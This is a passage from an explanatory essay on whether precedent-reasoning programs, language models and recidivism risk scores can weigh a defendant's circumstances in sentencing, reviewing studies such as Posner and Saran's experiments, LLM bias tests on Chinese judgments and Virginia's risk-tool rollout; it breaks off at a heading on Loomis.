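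Under this test, a third parent in the same position could get either result, but B must be spared because B has begun to repay, even though no earlier court relied on repayment. To imprison B, a judge would have to rank the breach of trust above the treatment and the repayment together. The harsher court never did so, since its defendant had repaid nothing. The more lenient court ranked the treatment above the breach, and extra mitigation can only strengthen the case for leniency. Imprisoning B would therefore create a new contradiction.

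A program given only facts and outcomes lacks information that lawyers use to choose between conflicting precedents. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one precedent points to a win for the plaintiff in a third case and another points to a win for the defendant. The facts alone leave the answer uncertain. A lawyer would usually resolve the conflict by asking which decision came later and which came from the higher court, but a program can't do this if its developer omits dates and courts from the data.

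Van Woerkom and colleagues measured how often such conflicts occur in records of people assessed by COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The inputs included age, sex, previous offences and time in jail, and the outcome was whether the person reoffended within two years. A record counted as consistent if no other record forced the opposite outcome. Only 473 of the 5,873 records (8%) were consistent.

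A few unusual people caused most of the conflicts. One was a 23-year-old man with 11 previous offences who did not reoffend. If his record were a precedent, nobody with a lower risk on every input would have reoffended, but 1,765 such people did. Another was a 49-year-old woman with no previous offences who did reoffend. Her record conflicts with those of 2,296 people who looked riskier but did not reoffend.

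The researchers observe that people who reoffend are not following precedent, so the low figure is not surprising. When they reduced the data to age and previous offences and relabelled it with a fixed rule, every record became consistent. Judges are supposed to treat like cases alike, so the same count on sentencing data would be more informative. But the measure is so strict that one exceptionally harsh sentence could make thousands of reasonable ones count as inconsistent.

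A program's outputs can also look inconsistent when the data leave out information it used. In a separate analysis of COMPAS's own outputs, van Woerkom and colleagues found that between 0% and 14% of its risk scores were consistent, depending on the type of score and the method. This was odd, because COMPAS reportedly calculates some of these scores with a fixed weighted sum, which should be almost perfectly consistent. They concluded that the likely cause was missing inputs, since the public data lacked several that COMPAS uses, such as a scale for drug problems. When they then tested the program's recommended level of supervision, which depends mainly on scores that the data did include, 84% of the recommendations were consistent.

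A sentencing database with no fields for motive or repayment would create the same illusion. A and B would have identical records, so if A got 6 months and B got 1 month, the sentences would appear contradictory even though the judges had distinguished the cases.

### Language models on the same task

Language models can read a whole judgment, but *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2025) tested a narrower skill, distinguishing cases from lists of their factors. It used pairs of imaginary trade secret cases, each built from four of CATO's factors. The models received the lists with a diagram of the concerns that each factor supported. A conventional program worked out the correct answers from formal rules.

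Each of the three tasks used 253 pairs of cases. The first was to list every distinction between the two cases in a pair. The second was to say whether a lawyer could emphasise a given distinction and whether the other side could downplay it. The third was to find every significant distinction, meaning one that a lawyer could emphasise and the other side could not downplay.

| Model | List the distinctions | Assess one distinction | Find all significant ones |
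|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 86% | 22% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 100% | 79% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 65% | 11% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 100% | 30% | 0% |

All six models could therefore spot differences easily but had trouble working out which ones mattered. In one example, gpt-oss-120b wrongly treated the fact that the two companies' products were identical as a significant distinction. It missed that the defendant in the precedent had used invasive techniques to get the information, which supported the same broader issue in a different way.

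Scores fell on the third task partly because a model had to find exactly the right set to get any credit. If a pair has four distinctions and a model assesses each one correctly 79% of the time, it will get all four right about 38% of the time. That is close to the 34% that Qwen3 scored with reasoning. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives about 72%, far above its actual 23%, so GPT-5 seems to have also had trouble carrying out the whole procedure at once.

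Zhang and colleagues also report that models produced longer reasoning for their wrong answers. On the second task, GPT-5's reasoning averaged 4,456 tokens (pieces of words) for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. This may only mean that harder questions take longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on both of the harder tasks, with slightly shorter reasoning for its wrong answers.

These scores are weak evidence of how well a model would handle B's case. The test resembles a logic puzzle with legal labels, and an ordinary program solves it perfectly. A developer who wanted reliable answers could have the language model pass the factors to such a program. The models also date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. But Zhang and colleagues warn that a model may look better on realistic legal stories than it is, because it can adapt arguments from similar cases in its training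 data.

Newer work suggests that models do not always use past cases as precedents. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) showed six Claude and GPT models similar past cases and asked them to approve or deny requests under written rules. When the past cases came without their outcomes, all six models approved fewer requests after seeing cases that deserved approval than after seeing cases that deserved denial. Perhaps a request looks weaker beside a strong one. If so, B might be treated more leniently beside A and more harshly beside a parent with an even sadder story, although B's conduct would be the same.

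### Someone has to notice the factor first

Before any of these methods can compare two cases, someone has to turn the facts into factors. In CATO a human analyst did this, and the program never received the facts. Small differences in wording can change which factor applies. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026), which looks for signals of CATO's factors inside language models, notes that one factor applies if a competitor could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart, and another if the competitor actually did so. A program reading B's file would similarly have to distinguish an offer to repay from a repayment.

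Recognising a listed factor is still easier than noticing that one is missing. Twelve of CATO's 26 factors, including deception and the use of invasive techniques, had no counterpart in HYPO. Bench-Capon thinks such additions were to be expected, because CATO's designers had analysed more cases. But people read those cases and decided which facts to add to the list. Neither program could have found the new factors by comparing the ones it already had.

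B's sentence depends on that step. Suppose the list contains only breach of trust and a clean record. A and B then have the same factors, and under the reason model A's prison sentence requires prison for B. A judge who spared B prison would appear to have reversed an established ranking. Once someone adds the child's treatment to the list, A's sentence no longer decides B's case. A court can use the reason model to check whether it may rely on the treatment, but the model doesn't prompt anyone to ask what the money was for.

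## Do language models respond to a defendant's circumstances as judges do?

A language model can read B's whole file, so nobody has to turn the facts into factors first. But the child's treatment may still have no effect on the model's sentence, or a different effect from the one it would have on a judge's. Researchers have tested something close to this by giving language models the files of cases that real judges had already decided, in versions that make the defendant more or less likeable.

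### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, built such a file from the case of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav general whom an international tribunal convicted of aiding war crimes and then acquitted on appeal. US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide, as appeal judges, whether to uphold the conviction. The main legal issue was whether helping an army that commits crimes is enough for a conviction, or the help must be "specifically directed" at the crimes.

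The researchers varied the precedent and the defendant. Half of the judges received an earlier decision that specific direction was unnecessary, which supported the conviction, and the other half received one that required it. Each judge read about either Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

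The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45%. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, then gave the case to 91 students at elite American law schools, who responded to the precedent and not to the defendant.

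In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. They ran each of the four versions 25 times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. The table gives the share of decisions that upheld the conviction, calculated from the paper's reported differences and regression results.

| Defendant | Precedent favours | GPT-4o | 31 judges | 91 students |
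|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | conviction | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Unsympathetic | conviction | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Sympathetic | acquittal | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic | acquittal | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The judges' figures include Spamann and Klöhn's later correction of three votes that contradicted the judges' own written reasons. That is probably why the gap between the two defendants is smaller here, at about 37 percentage points.

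When the precedent supported convicting the sympathetic Horvat, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, a rate 60 percentage points higher than the judges'. Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o is a formalist, meaning that it decides by the legal rule and precedent alone, regardless of sympathy or consequences. They describe the judges as realists, who also respond to moral and practical considerations.

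Some of these results fit the label "formalist" only loosely. GPT-4o upheld the conviction 76% of the time even when the precedent favoured acquittal. This was not necessarily a legal error, because the precedent was persuasive rather than binding. Posner and Saran suspect that the model generally leans towards upholding convictions, perhaps because most real appeals fail. GPT-4o was also less consistent than the label suggests. When Posner and Saran later repeated the 100 runs with the same settings, 24 of the decisions changed.

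The evidence about the judges is weaker still. Judging by the percentages, only ten judges saw Horvat's case with a precedent for conviction, and four of them upheld his conviction. With so few judges, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Judges also upheld Horvat's conviction much more often when the precedent was for acquittal than when it was for conviction, which neither sympathy nor respect for precedent can explain. The two defendants fared almost equally with a precedent for acquittal, so nearly all of the sympathy effect comes from those ten judges, whose decisions are also the hardest to explain.

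A larger experiment adds support for the general finding. In *Judges in the Lab*, 299 judges from seven countries decided an international criminal appeal and set a prison sentence. The researchers varied the precedent, the defendant's attributes and an anchor (a sentence length the judges saw before choosing their own). The precedent had a barely detectable effect, which the researchers estimated was smaller than the effects of the anchor and of legally irrelevant facts about the defendant.

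### What it means to ignore Horvat's remorse

Horvat's regret has no bearing on whether the law requires specific direction. A model that ignores his regret when answering that question is following the law, so the experiment doesn't show that the model can't recognise mitigating circumstances. If the same model had to sentence Horvat, his regret and his work for reconciliation could properly reduce the sentence. Posner and Saran acknowledge that remorse could matter here if a judge took it as a sign that the defendant never had a guilty state of mind, but neither the judges nor GPT-4o gave this as a reason.

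Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by telling it that real judges often consider how sympathetic a defendant is and that it should do the same. GPT-4o then mentioned Horvat's later conduct but still treated the two defendants alike. In one answer, it called his reconciliation efforts notable but added that "they do not mitigate the severity of his actions during the war". That is a fair point about guilt but would be a poor reason to refuse a lower sentence, because remorse can reduce a sentence without making the crime less serious. Asking GPT-4o specifically to consider the defendant's regret made no significant difference.

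When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to predict how 25 judges would vote, it answered that 17 or 18 would uphold the conviction, whichever version of the case it was given. They also gave it Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers* (1949), a story in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped explorers who killed and ate a companion. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would uphold Horvat's conviction, two would overturn it and one would be unable to decide. It could therefore describe other ways of judging, but when told to adopt each judge's philosophy and decide the case itself, it upheld the conviction every time. As a realist, it gave moral and practical reasons for the same result.

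The defendant's character affected GPT-4o's responses only when the prompt asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar. Posner and Saran say this made it more like a human judge, but as they report the result, GPT-4o was more likely to approve the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, which is the reverse of what the judges did. They say in the abstract of their working paper, first posted in January 2025, that their prompts had "no success", and that still seems the better summary.

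### The official story

The judges would also look like formalists to someone who read only their written explanations. None of the explanations mentioned sympathy. Precedent was cited in 61% of them and the statute in 34%, compared with 99% and 76% of GPT-4o's.

Posner and Saran call this public account of judging the "official story". In it, legal rules are clear, and a judge who applies them seldom has much choice about the result. Language models learn from opinions and textbooks that repeat this story, so they may learn how judges justify their decisions without learning the real reasons for them. Further training on opinions wouldn't obviously help, because a model cannot learn to weigh a factor from opinions that leave it out. At best it might learn a statistical link between certain kinds of case and certain outcomes. Posner called the gap between public reasons and real ones "the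 paradox of the official story" in an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

The official story is a plausible explanation but probably an incomplete one. Language models are also trained on the work of scholars who criticise it, and GPT-4o could evidently predict that Fuller's judges would disagree. Posner and Saran suggest that developers may also have trained their models to respect the law. When they asked GPT-4o to decide a case unethically, it objected at length, then agreed only with disclaimers.

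The problem should be smaller in sentencing, because mitigation is lawful there and judges have good reason to record it. It returns when the law discourages judges from relying on their real reason. Under the binding American guidelines, for example, a judge who was moved by the child's illness might have written mainly about B's early repayment, because that could count as accepting responsibility. A model trained on that explanation would learn to reduce sentences for repayment, and would give A the same reduction if A repaid the money out of later winnings.

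### A car accident under two kinds of law

American judges rarely hear war-crimes appeals. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a more ordinary dispute. A woman was severely injured in a car that her friend was driving. Her damages for pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life came to $750,000. Nebraska law would let her recover the full amount, but Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

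The researchers assigned some judges to Wyoming, where a rule required them to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. They assigned others to South Dakota, where a standard required the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took this to mean the state where both friends lived at the time. They also varied where the accident happened and made one of the friends more sympathetic, for example a paramedic instead of a drug dealer.

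In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same materials to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. GPT-5 chose the expected law in all 200 runs, while the judges chose it in 32 of 61 cases (52%). Sympathy for one of the friends had no significant effect on the choices of either GPT-5 or the judges.

Much of the gap comes from the South Dakota cases, where the judges chose the expected law in 22 of 48. Posner and Saran doubt that the other 26 decisions were all wrong. South Dakota's standard lists several connections to consider, including the place of the injury, and a shared home state is only "likely" to be decisive. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there, which may have been a legitimate use of discretion. Under the Wyoming rule, where the right answer is much clearer, the judges got 10 of 13 cases right.

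Although the South Dakota standard left room for argument, GPT-5 applied the law of the shared home state in all 100 runs, in effect treating the standard as a rule. This matters more for B than the perfect score does, because "a proportionate sentence" is also a standard. A model that always reaches the same answer under such a standard could just as consistently give B the usual sentence for theft.

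Posner and Saran tested other models on both cases. The table shows the models that they tried on both, together with GPT-5.

| Model | Effect of sympathy in the war-crimes appeal | Expected law in the accident case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | None | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | More lenient at one of two settings | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | More lenient at both settings | 50% |
| o4-mini (2025) | None | 79% |
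| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Harsher at one of two settings | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | None | 100% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Not tested | 100% |

The two models that showed the same kind of leniency as the judges in the appeal also followed the expected law least often in the accident case. With so few models, this may be a coincidence, and GPT-4.1 got its score by always applying the law of the friends' home state, even in Wyoming, where that was always wrong. No model showed a sympathy effect in the accident case.

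The length of the case file seems unlikely to explain why GPT-4o showed no sympathy effect. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran suggest that the model may have missed the cues about the defendant because it could not take in the whole file and worked partly from summaries. But by their own account, the cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. Gemini 3 Pro read the whole file and showed no sympathy effect either.

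Results for one model may not hold for another, even when both are recent. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models advised people whether to break a contract for a better offer if they could fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The models were advising a party, not judging a case, but the results suggest that a court choosing a model may also be choosing a view of the law.

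### Were the judges mistaken or doing justice?

The argument that the judges made a mistake starts with their duties. *Heart Versus Head* (2015), an article on whether feelings influence judges, notes that judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings about the people in a case. Horvat and Vuković faced the same charge on the same evidence. If one of them stays in prison because he was rude about the tribunal, the law has treated him badly, even if he is unpleasant.

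Posner and Saran are more sympathetic to the judges. They think judges who can depart from a rule when it would produce a bad result protect the public from absurd outcomes and help maintain confidence in the courts. They argue that GPT-4o was not the better judge, since it decided like a law student and nobody thinks students make better judges than professionals. This argument is weaker than they suggest, because students could be worse judges overall and still be right to ignore Horvat's later good works. GPT-4o also did not reason much like the students, since 63% of them discussed the policy effects of their decision and GPT-4o never did.

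The accident case offers some evidence that judges were trying to do justice. Only 31% of the judges applied the damages cap, although the expected law required it in 46% of their cases. Posner and Saran think some judges may have found it unfair to deny an injured woman full compensation, though the sample is too small to be sure. Both Wyoming judges who avoided the cap when the rule required it relied on a public policy exception. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, after the experiment, because it violated the right to a jury trial.

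But there was also a good deal of plain error. Of the 29 judges who did not choose the expected law, 19 avoided the cap and 10 imposed it. Concern for Parker cannot explain those ten decisions, because they left her with less money than the expected law would have given her. In South Dakota, 14 of the 26 unexpected decisions relied on the friends now living in different states, although the relevant fact was where they lived at the time of the accident. A simpler explanation is that most of these judges, who had 50 minutes to read the file, misread the law, though some may have wanted a particular result and chosen a convenient argument for it.

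Neither case fits Aristotle's idea of equity well. A legislature that caps damages for pain and suffering has surely foreseen badly hurt plaintiffs, since they are the people a cap affects. Horvat's remorse after the war does not reveal a gap in the definition of aiding a crime. In both experiments, a judge who departed from the law was probably either mistaken or substituting a personal view for the lawmaker's. A judge who gave B a shorter sentence because of the child would be doing neither, since that is ordinary mitigation.

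### When the model has to choose a sentence

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) asked language models to sentence defendants. They took 1,100 Chinese judgments and changed one fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial online. Legal experts chose 65 characteristics that should not affect the sentence. The researchers left out cases in which the law made a characteristic relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. They compared the sentences that 16 models gave to different versions of the same case.

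In the main test, which covered 15 of the models at the lowest randomness setting, changing one of these facts altered the outcome in more than 15% of cases on average. Some of these changes may have been noise, because a model can give different answers to identical inputs even at that setting. The researchers therefore also looked for changes that went in the same direction across many cases. They made 96 comparisons for each model, using a threshold that chance alone would pass one time in ten, so they could expect about ten false positives per model. Fourteen of the 15 models had significantly more.

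The models' biases often resembled those that earlier studies had found in real courts. When the defendant's sex affected the sentence, models generally gave women shorter sentences. When household registration affected it, they tended to punish people registered in rural areas more harshly than those registered in cities. Some models also responded to the sexual orientation of the people involved, which Chinese judgments seldom record, so those judgments are unlikely to be the only source of bias. Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones tended to be more biased, as we would expect if they had learned the judges' biases along with their sentences.

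These findings seem to conflict with Posner and Saran's, since GPT-4o ignored an irrelevant fact about a war criminal while most of these models reacted to irrelevant facts about ordinary defendants. This is probably partly because the studies asked for different kinds of answer. A slight leaning against a defendant can add two months to a sentence, but it will rarely turn an acquittal into a conviction. The Chinese study could also detect smaller effects. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 90% of its 50 runs for the sympathetic defendant and 84% of its 50 runs for the unsympathetic one, and a real difference of that size would be hard to tell from chance with so few runs.

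The models in *LLMs on Trial* were mostly small or medium-sized and did not reason at length before answering. Their sentences also differed from the real ones by more than five years on average. Hu, Xue and colleagues found that newer models were no less biased than older ones, but their comparison ended in 2025. Countries also differ on which circumstances are irrelevant to sentencing. The defendant's wealth affected the sentence in 10 of 13 models. The researchers count this as bias, but German courts must consider an offender's financial circumstances.

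### Remorse and the models of 2026

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 disputed American criminal cases, and a practising lawyer reviewed them. Twenty models then played jurors with various backgrounds and political views. Each juror chose a verdict with and without a statement in which the defendant expressed remorse, asked for sympathy or justified the act. An expert had rated the seriousness of every possible verdict from 0 (not guilty) to 15.

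The statement left the verdict unchanged in 68% to 86% of decisions, depending on the model. On average, it made the verdicts of five models milder and those of the other fifteen more severe. Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts became milder by 0.55 points, while those of GPT-5.5 became harsher by 0.11 and those of Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.39. Remorse itself reduced severity for DeepSeek V4 and the Gemini models, among others. It increased severity for Grok and a few GPT models, with some jurors treating regret as an admission of guilt.

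Some of the statements resembled B's story. One woman, charged with concealing a murder weapon, said she had wanted to protect her family from retaliation. A Gemini 3 Flash juror that had found her guilty without the statement acquitted her with it. In a bribery case, a Claude Haiku 4.5 juror changed its verdict from not guilty to guilty, partly because the defendant's statement contained an admission.

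These jurors were deciding guilt, so the results do not show how the same models would sentence. Remorse is not a defence to most crimes, and a juror may reasonably treat "I'm sorry I did it" as evidence that the defendant did it. At B's sentencing hearing, guilt is no longer in dispute, so the same words should count in B's favour or not at all, and a model that still counted them against B would be punishing B for apologising.

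The strongest influence Wu found was similarity between juror and defendant. Most models became milder after the statement when the defendant's background suited the juror's politics, and harsher when it did not. Wu partly invited this by telling each model to play a particular person, whereas a court would presumably ask for an impartial judge. But any scheme that gives a model a human character to make it sympathetic may also give it that character's prejudices.

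### A direct test on the two thefts

A direct test would give a model two files that differ only in what the thief did with the money, like the pairs that Volokh's contest would need, and have it sentence each one many times. The test would also need a control, such as a change in B's home town, which should have no effect. A model that shortened B's sentence because of the child, but not because of the home town, would be responding to the right fact. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) takes this approach to legal AI in general, separating the changes to a case that should affect the answer from those that should not. In its formal version of the law, mitigating factors move the sentencing range in a fixed direction. This makes the correct response easy to check, but it leaves out facts like good standing, which can count for or against the offender.

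Some existing systems might help a model notice B's circumstances but would not settle how much weight to give them. Chen and colleagues have a second model rate their system's list of sentencing factors, and their instructions give restitution, confession and a guilty plea as examples, but not motive. B's repayment therefore fits the examples better than B's reason for stealing. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) has a language model play the defence lawyer and search the facts for mental illness, youth or duress. If the defendant was in a desperate situation, the model has to argue that the conduct was inevitable. The model acting as judge would therefore receive information about the child's illness, but as part of an argument that B was not responsible at all, when B is responsible and wants a shorter sentence.

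The test would also need human judges. If a model gave A 6 months and B 5, the researchers would know that motive had some effect, but not whether a one-month reduction was enough. They could ask a few dozen judges to sentence A and B from the same two files, then compare the judges' average reduction with the model's. The judges would have to read the full files and know that they may lawfully consider B's reason.

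## Would predicting reoffending avoid copying past judgments?

Comparing a model's sentences with those of a few dozen judges still treats the judges as the standard. Another proposal is to use risk scores, where the label for each past case is what the person did later rather than what a judge decided. Careless sentences would no longer count as correct answers in training, and researchers could check the predictions against whether people reoffended.

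### The bail study

The strongest early evidence for this approach comes from bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) chose bail because the decision depends on predicting what the defendant would do if released. They used New York City records to train a model made of many decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The model predicted crime, which mainly meant missed court dates.

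In a simulation, using the model to decide whom to jail reduced crime by up to 24.7% without changing the share of defendants jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the researchers found that these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

Such figures are hard to establish, because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done outside. If judges jail 30 of 100 defendants, the data cover only how the other 70 behaved after release. The 30 might have behaved differently from released defendants with similar records, because a judge may have jailed them for a reason missing from the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

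Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by comparing lenient judges with stricter ones, who see similar defendants because courts assign cases almost at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a stricter judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and let the model pick ten of them to jail. They know how the remaining 80 behaved because the lenient judge released them. If fewer of these 80 missed court than the 80 whom the stricter judge released, the model chose the extra ten better than the stricter judge did.

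This comparison can test only a decision to jail more people. It can't show what would happen if the model released someone whom even the lenient judge had jailed. The 41.9% figure involves releasing many people whom judges jailed, so it depends more on estimates of how they would have behaved. Even so, the study gives good reason to think judges make many avoidable errors when predicting who will miss court.

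### Old decisions in the new data

Predicting reoffending instead of sentences does not remove earlier official decisions from the data. Most risk tools use a person's criminal record as an input, and each conviction is itself a past judgment. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) warn that the number of prior convictions is likely to reflect racial differences in policing and prosecution as much as actual criminal activity.

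Rearrests have the same weakness when used as labels. Suppose that 30% of the people released in each of two neighbourhoods commit another offence, but police catch half of the reoffenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. The rearrest rates are then 15% and 7.5%. A model trained on these data would rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, although both groups are equally likely to reoffend.

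Some developers therefore train on convictions instead. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* explains that this avoids labelling people as reoffenders because of a wrongful arrest, but misses crimes that police never detect or courts never punish. Training on convictions does not fix uneven policing, though, because the police usually have to catch someone before a court can convict them. If courts convict two thirds of the people arrested in each neighbourhood, the rates become 10% and 5%, and the first neighbourhood still looks twice as risky.

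### Youth lowers blame and raises risk

Even with better data, risk scores would have a more basic problem in sentencing, because they don't measure blame. A bail decision depends almost entirely on what the defendant might do next, but a sentence also has to reflect how much the defendant is to blame.

The conflict is clearest for young offenders. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, note that American law often treats youth as a reason for leniency, even for people in their early twenties. Young people tend to be more impulsive and more easily influenced by their peers, which makes them less blameworthy but also more likely to offend again.

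Stevenson and Slobogin found that age alone could explain almost 60% of the variation in the violence score produced by COMPAS, the commercial program whose records van Woerkom and colleagues tested for consistency. Criminal history, gender and race each explained substantially less. *Risk assessment tools designed against youth offenders*, an article in the Californian prison newspaper San Quentin News, quotes their finding that 18-year-olds' risk scores are on average twice as high as 40-year-olds'.

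Suppose A is 40 and B is an 18-year-old parent. B is less to blame because of the motive and, in many courts, because of age. But a score that depends mostly on age would probably be higher for B than for A. If a judge lengthened B's sentence because of that score, B would be punished more for being young, even though youth makes B less to blame.

That is not necessarily a mistake. If one purpose of prison is to protect the public, a court may have reason to consider a real danger, whatever its cause. Stevenson and Slobogin accept that a judge may be entitled to balance greater risk against lower blame. They object that a judge who sees only the words "high risk" can't do this, because the label doesn't show how much of the score comes from age. The label also suggests bad character, so a judge may blame a defendant for being young.

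Stevenson and Slobogin compare this with *Huckaby v. Florida*, a death penalty case from the 1970s. The trial judge accepted that Huckaby's serious mental illness reduced his blame, but still sentenced him to death, partly because the crime was gruesome. The Florida Supreme Court reversed the sentence because the gruesomeness was a direct result of the illness. Stevenson and Slobogin agree that the same illness could not both reduce his blame and increase it.

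Their remedy is for risk tools to show which factors contributed most to a defendant's score. This would help a judge who wanted to set aside the part due to age, but the judge would still have to decide how many months of leniency youth deserves. Mental illness, drug use and lack of education raise the same difficulty, since each can increase predicted risk and reduce blame.

### Judges already predict danger

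Supporters of risk scores can fairly reply that judges already consider how dangerous a defendant is, and that without a score they rely on experience and intuition. The relevant comparison is therefore between a score and a judge's guess, and there is some evidence that the score is more accurate.

An earlier experiment had found that ordinary people predicted reoffending about as well as algorithms. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated it under similar conditions and got nearly the same result. But the algorithms did better than people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants weren't told immediately whether each prediction was right, and judges rarely get such quick feedback. Algorithms also did better than people when both had more detailed information about each defendant.

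The people in these experiments were not judges in a courtroom. *Man and machine*, the March 2026 review, describes comparisons between people and algorithms as mixed. Experiments leave out much of what a judge would see and hear, while studies of real courts have missing outcomes. A judge may notice genuine remorse that no database records, or may be misled by a defendant's manner.

The tools are only moderately accurate. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't, so a coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. *Man and machine* reports values from 0.57 to 0.75 for tools used in sentencing, in studies of more than 500 people. At 0.65, a tool would rank about 35 in 100 such pairs the wrong way round, though that may still be better than a judge's guess.

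The reply is effective against anyone who wants judges to ignore scores but keep relying on their own predictions. But it doesn't show that a more accurate prediction leads to a fairer sentence, because seeing a score may also change how judges think about the other facts. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read short profiles of defendants, some of which included an estimate of the risk of reoffending. The estimate reduced the probability of incarceration for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4% and raised it for relatively poor ones from 45.8% to 61.2%.

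One possible explanation is that judges without a risk score saw poverty as a reason for leniency, while those with a score saw it as a sign of danger. If so, B's money troubles might help B in a hearing without a risk score and hurt B in a hearing with one.

### What happened in Virginia

Virginia's courts began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s, and Stevenson and Doleac studied the effects. For people convicted of nonviolent felonies, such as drug offences, larceny and fraud, a score below a cutoff led to a recommendation against jail or prison. For sex offenders, a high score raised the top of the recommended range. Judges could ignore the advice in both cases.

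Defendants with scores just below and just above the cutoff were very similar, so Stevenson and Doleac compared them to see whether the advice mattered. Nonviolent offenders just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Still, judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations to keep someone out of jail or prison.

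Stevenson and Doleac then compared sentences before and after the change, using offenders whom the policy didn't cover as a control group. Overall, nonviolent offenders were just as likely to be locked up as before, and for about as long, but sentences became shorter for those with low scores and longer for those with high scores. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the change had put more of the most dangerous people in prison. In their *Online Appendix* (2023), the share of people convicted of another felony within three years rose by 0.8 percentage points relative to the control group, which could easily be due to chance.

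Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient with young defendants. Defendants under 23 received sentences about 24% shorter than those of older defendants with the same risk score and recommended sentence, according to figures in the appendix. The policy still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and lengthened their sentences by 12%, relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53%. The judges' leniency prevented most of the harm to young defendants, but it also limited how much the tool could reduce crime.

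A study that compares predictions, like the bail study, counts it as an error if a judge releases a 19-year-old who then misses court. But the judge may have known the risk and thought jail was wrong for someone so young. Kleinberg and colleagues considered some other goals judges might have, such as preventing violent crime or reducing racial disparities. Stevenson and Doleac think such studies may still have overestimated judges' mistakes, because judges are reluctant to jail the young.

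Judges in Virginia used their discretion to be merciful to the young, but they also gave Black defendants sentences roughly 12% to 15% longer than other defendants with the same score and recommended sentence, according to the appendix. Differences that the researchers couldn't measure may explain some of this gap, but it is a serious objection to trusting judges' departures in general. Judges also don't favour the young everywhere. Stevenson and Slobogin cite a review of about 60 studies of age and sentence length, in which 57% found longer sentences for younger offenders and 40% for older ones.

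Virginia's tool was also a weak predictor, so its failure to reduce crime does not show that a better one would fail. It scored 0.58 on a measure where a coin toss scores 0.5. Stevenson and Doleac built a more flexible model with much more information, but it scored only 0.59. They think low-level nonviolent offenders are too similar to rank easily. Two first offenders who committed the same theft would be even harder to tell apart.

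In the final version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strictly following the tool's recommendations, instead of letting judges use discretion, would have reduced incarceration but increased sentences for young people. More generally, *Man and machine* finds that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them.

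### The challenge in *Loomis*

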